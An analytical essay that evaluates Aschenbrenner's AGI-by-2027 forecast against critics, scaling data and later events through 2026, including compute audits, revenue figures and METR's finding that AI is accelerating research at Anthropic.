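Language models had already used much of the good text on the internet, an obstacle to the whole count that Aschenbrenner takes especially seriously. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, contains more than 100 trillion, but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Labs can train on the same text more than once, but the benefit almost disappears after about 16 passes.

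The Chinchilla study recommends increasing data and parameters in equal proportion, so 2 more OOMs of compute call for 1 more OOM of data. Ten times Llama 3's training data would be 150 trillion tokens, five times what Common Crawl offers after deduplication. Companies could still build larger clusters, but each additional OOM of compute would improve models less. Aschenbrenner writes that without something new, progress would plateau despite the investment.

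He nevertheless expects the labs to find a way round the shortage of data, partly because insiders seemed confident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had guessed that data would not block progress. This is weak evidence, since Amodei's company depends on investors who believe the same. Aschenbrenner's comparison with a student is a better argument. A model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student stops to think, attempts the exercises, fails and tries again, and so learns far more from the same pages. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, similarly improved on the human games it had learned from by playing millions of games against itself.

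Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that this is only faith that researchers will find a solution. He also noted that Aschenbrenner cites a talk about AlphaGo in which the speaker warns that most language tasks, unlike Go, have no clear criterion of success. That objection is fair for legal advice or business strategy, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. Programming is also a large part of AI research, the job Aschenbrenner most needs AI to take over.

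### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner says his error bars are large, and that progress could stall at the data wall or the trends could break. He also has an argument for short timelines that doesn't depend on 2027. He used to think it unreasonable to expect AGI in this particular decade, as if the present were special. He changed his mind when he decided people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years.

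For example, suppose someone thinks AGI will take between 0 and 12 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for eight years, until 2031, and by 0.2 OOMs a year after that. The chance of AGI arriving by 2031 is then 8/12, or 67%, which is about 8% a year. After 2031, the chance drops to under 2% a year, and the last 4 OOMs take another twenty years. The yearly chance is higher before 2031 only because companies are increasing effective compute faster.

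The slowdown is essential to this argument, and Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to expect one. A company that spent $1 million on a model can later spend $1 billion, but once clusters cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, spending can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. Money and talented people have also been moving into research on algorithms at a rate that cannot last. He concludes that if this decade's scale-up does not produce AGI, AGI may be a long way off.

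The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the requirement for AGI probably lies within the OOMs that companies can reach. nost's objection to Gwern also applies here. Racing through ten OOMs would make little difference if AGI needed a hundred, or needed an idea that compute does not supply. The argument also supports "this decade" much better than it supports 2027. With the even spread in the example, 2027 is no more likely than 2026 or 2029.

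### The school-age scale

The 2027 date therefore depends on the comparison with children. In Aschenbrenner's best-known chart, effective compute rises along the left axis, while labels on the right run from preschooler to elementary schooler, smart high-schooler and automated AI researcher. In *AGI by 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that this double axis "makes no sense, and presupposes its own conclusion". The scaling laws don't specify how many OOMs separate a high-schooler from a researcher. Aschenbrenner assumes this distance is similar to the one from preschooler to high-schooler.

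Marcus also denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-schooler. Some of his examples, such as working as a lifeguard, are irrelevant because Aschenbrenner's claim is about remote jobs. More relevantly, good high-school students sometimes design a whole computer system alone or enter original work in science fairs, and Marcus knew of no case in which GPT-4 had done either. Comparing models with students on a single axis also hides how uneven the models' abilities are. Kannegieter pointed out that they could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, yet invented court cases for a legal brief.

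Aschenbrenner had conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed". He answered that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence and that its failures came largely from hobbling. The gains from chain-of-thought show that some of them did. But the rating is nearly impossible to test, because he can blame any failure on hobbling. His evidence also changes along the scale, from mostly samples that impressed people at the time for GPT-2 to mostly exam results for GPT-4.

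He remarks that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child. A five-year-old takes twelve years to become a high-schooler of seventeen, and another twelve to reach twenty-nine. But age stops being a useful guide to ability at the point where Aschenbrenner needs it, because most people of twenty-nine cannot do AI research, and those who can have had years of specialised training.

Aschenbrenner answers doubts about whether scaling improves abilities, and not just loss, by arguing that benchmark scores also rise smoothly with scale. "It's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph," he writes in a footnote. His example is OpenAI's report of a consistent trend on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute, measured by the average logarithm of the pass rate. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks falling loss is no evidence of better abilities.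 But a model could make steady progress on such a graph by improving from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 100, and still be useless to an employer. A smooth line is also less impressive when people are free to choose the graph after seeing the results.

His second reply is that skeptics of deep learning keep being proved wrong. When researchers released the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems. Its creators wrote that larger models alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning, and that new algorithms would probably be needed. Within about a year, Google's Minerva reached 50%. But Minerva had extra training on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, and it took a majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem. Davidson and colleagues estimate that those two changes were worth more than 2,000 times the compute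 on two mathematics benchmarks. MATH's creators were largely right that progress needed better methods, but those methods arrived much sooner than forecasters expected. The episode supports Aschenbrenner's confidence in unhobbling more than his confidence in extrapolating straight lines on a graph.

Some of the critics' claims have held up less well than Aschenbrenner's. Kannegieter wrote in 2024 that large language models cannot reason, but later models have proved open conjectures. The objection to the scale doesn't depend on that claim. A smooth trend can help predict a model's next test score, but predicting when a model will be able to replace an AI researcher also requires knowing what score the job demands, which Aschenbrenner does not estimate.

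## Is it sound to extend these trends in a straight line, and what has happened since?

Gwern and Aschenbrenner both extend a trend beyond the data behind it, and the usual objection is that every exponential ends. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which starts out exponential and then flattens. In the simplest version, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − x/K)

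where x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as a true exponential, and at 10% it is 90% as fast. Noisy early data therefore fit both curves about equally well. The objection is correct, but it does not favour a slower forecast by itself, since the same data cannot tell a skeptic where the ceiling is either.

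### When do exponentials end?

In 2024, Kannegieter gave specific reasons to expect trouble. One was that models hallucinate, or make things up. An AI researcher that occasionally invented a result, and then built further work on it, would soon produce nothing usable. He thought internet access would not help much, because the model would still have to judge which sources to trust. He also pointed out that experts never write down much of what they know, so a model cannot learn it from text. Artificial training data is not an easy substitute, because whoever generates it must already know what realistic data looks like.

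Kannegieter thought all of these problems could be solved, but he expected that to take new tools and more time, perhaps a decade beyond 2027. Some of his evidence quickly went out of date. He cited GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers, and a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. He mistook these weaknesses of 2024 models for limits of deep learning. His point about unwritten expertise has held up better. A company can generate any number of mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it has no comparable source of data on what an experienced manager knows.

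In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but denies that this is a reason to expect AI trends to flatten now. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power made the same mistake about a rising trend. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to a METR chart of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was above their curve.

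Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they do not show how often trends flatten when forecasters predict they will. He also gives an example of a trend that did end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, if a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

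T / (T + s)

He dates the scaling era from 2019, so T is 7. That gives a 7/9 chance, or 78%, that the trend lasts at least two more years, and an even chance that it lasts at least seven more. This is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, but it depends on what one counts as the trend. Benchmark scores and the size of the largest training runs both rose quickly from 2019, and one can stall while the other continues.

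The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* makes a related point about METR's chart, which plots the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to the post, models with only pretraining levelled off in 2023 at tasks of a few minutes, and the line stayed straight because models trained to reason replaced them. The post also objected that the line had few points and that, even if extended, it would reach month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031. In 2026 its author added, "It looks like I was wrong!", without specifying which argument had failed. The observation about reasoning models still suggests that a long straight line can consist of several shorter curves, each of which flattens, so anyone who extends such a line is assuming that another method will arrive in time.

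### An audit after one year

In June 2025, an audit compared Aschenbrenner's numbers with public data. It started from an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and extended this at half an OOM a year:

C = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5t)

where t is the number of years since March 2023. It then compared the line with Epoch AI's estimates for newer models, and used company statements and industry estimates for everything else.

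| | Aschenbrenner's line for 2025 | Public data in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations by June | xAI's Grok 3 above the line by 0.3–0.4 OOM; recent OpenAI and Anthropic models below it by 0.2–0.5 |
| Largest cluster | 300,000 chips, 0.3 gigawatts | 100,000–150,000 chips, about 0.15 gigawatts |
| Yearly investment | $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
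| AI chips made | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| Revenue, as a yearly rate | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft in January, $10 billion at OpenAI in June |

The audit found that investment, chips and electricity were on schedule, but single clusters were behind. It also found that revenue had passed its first checkpoint but was growing too slowly to meet the next ones. Its overall conclusion was that Aschenbrenner's pace was roughly right.

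That verdict is somewhat generous. Aschenbrenner expected AI chips to take up a mid-teens percentage of the most advanced chip production in 2025. The audit put the share at 6–7% but still counted the checkpoint as met. Its estimate for algorithmic efficiency also contains a mistake. It multiplied the published improvements since GPT-4, got a total gain of 3.5 to 10 times, and divided by 15 months to reach 0.4–0.8 OOM a year. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, which gives only 0.24–0.44, just short of Aschenbrenner's 0.5. (The companies may have had unpublished improvements as well.)

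The audit also attributes to Aschenbrenner a forecast of half an OOM a year from unhobbling, and finds that progress matched it. The first chapter of *Situational Awareness* does not seem to contain that figure. Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his count because he cannot measure it, so the match is weak evidence about his forecast.

Both misses had narrowed by late 2026. Aschenbrenner's trend line implied a one-gigawatt cluster in 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre had reached 946 megawatts by September. He also expected a company to reach annualised revenue of $20–40 billion by the end of 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. OpenAI was at about $20 billion at the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic at a reported $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI at over $40 billion in August. Their combined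 rate had passed $100 billion, but neither company had reached that figure alone.

### Less compute than forecast

The training runs themselves fell much further behind. By December 2026, 3.75 years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner's line gives

2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^1.875 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at least 16 times (1.2 OOMs) below the trend line. He also says outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's compute. The audit used a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, so Anthropic was probably further behind the trend in 2025 than it appeared.

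The word "most" leaves room for larger models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If he is right, the largest run would return almost to Aschenbrenner's line.

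Other companies publish even less. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) call their uncertainty "extremely wide" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The chips were available. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is almost exactly half an OOM. Companies evidently used much of the increase for purposes other than larger single runs, such as serving customers and running experiments.

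Effective compute can stay on trend even if training compute falls short, because more efficient algorithms can make up the difference. Aschenbrenner's line requires 3.75 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in effective compute over 3.75 years. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations supplies only 0.7 of them, so algorithmic efficiency would have to supply the other 3.1 by improving about 6.6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated an improvement of about sixfold a year, or 0.78 OOMs.

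| OOMs from GPT-4 to December 2026 | Compute | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's line | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10²⁶ operations, efficiency at his 0.5 a year | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 10²⁶ operations, efficiency at sixfold a year | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

In the last row, effective compute is nearly where Aschenbrenner expected, but the mix of factors behind it is very different. I would not put much weight on the match.

 

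Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores, which also rise when a company improves a model after pretraining. Their sixfold figure may therefore include gains that Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling and not count.

Pretraining loss can no longer show whether the trends have held, because benchmark scores now rise even when loss does not fall. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but Kaplan gives them 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning made most of the difference. This supports Aschenbrenner's decision to count sources of progress besides compute, and it counts against forecasting abilities from the loss curve alone.

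Loss has started falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code the company had kept out of training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that capability scores did not speed up to match, and that researchers disagree about why.

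### Can AI do an AI researcher's job?

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether a system can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The most impressive evidence that such a system may be close comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But an AI researcher must often decide which problem is worth the computing time, whereas a mathematician can state the problem in advance and check the proof afterwards.

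Software tasks are closer to the actual job. By April 2026, on METR's measure, models succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. Todd notes that most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year.

An 80% success rate means one failure in five, and failures are more common on longer tasks. Someone has to find those failures before building on the results, so Kannegieter's worry about unreliable research assistants still applied.

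Anthropic's staff had not handed their research over to Claude by December 2026, so Aschenbrenner's test was still unmet, with a year left before his deadline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation from the company's internal data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of that year. Given that projection, Aschenbrenner's deadline no longer looked unrealistic.

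### How other forecasters did

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

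He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Extending a straight line would have worked well here, but only using the data since the speed-up.

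Todd's successful and failed forecasts are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by this point.

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on a test of real software repairs were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's AI would reach superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it somewhat later, because growth in compute and staff should slow. Aschenbrenner gives the same reason for thinking that AGI will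 come this decade or much later.

Forecast timelines shortened again in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a dramatic change in the AI Futures Project's dates and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Forecasts still differ by more than a decade. In a debate that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

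### Faster than a straight line?

The November revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

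The estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Another possible explanation for the faster pace is that companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, which would speed up progress only temporarily. Progress on the Epoch index had already nearly doubled in 2024, before AI could have helped researchers much.

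In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose compute and better methods each contribute half of normal progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and computing time for experiments. If both matter equally and computing time is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, and raises it to about 10 because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

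The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives methods improving 1.8 times as fast and a labour gain of about 3.2 times. Even these lower figures would be a reason to doubt a straight line, because AI that speeds up its own development could push progress above the trend. Aschenbrenner's extrapolation could therefore be too slow as well as too fast.

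Aschenbrenner told his investors in a letter dated 24 November 2026 that he now expects superintelligence in 2028. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that he also disclosed a 65% loss for his hedge fund in the third quarter. Most of the loss came in July, when the fund's bets on AI stocks, made partly with borrowed money, went wrong and it had to sell most of its public holdings.

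The loss is poor evidence that his forecast is wrong. If a fund holds $3 of shares for every $1 of its investors' money, a 20% fall in prices wipes out 60% of that money, and lenders may force the fund to sell before prices recover. Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than ever. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, so by the end of June it had grown to about 5.4 times its January value. That gain is equally poor evidence that he is right, since share prices follow expectations.
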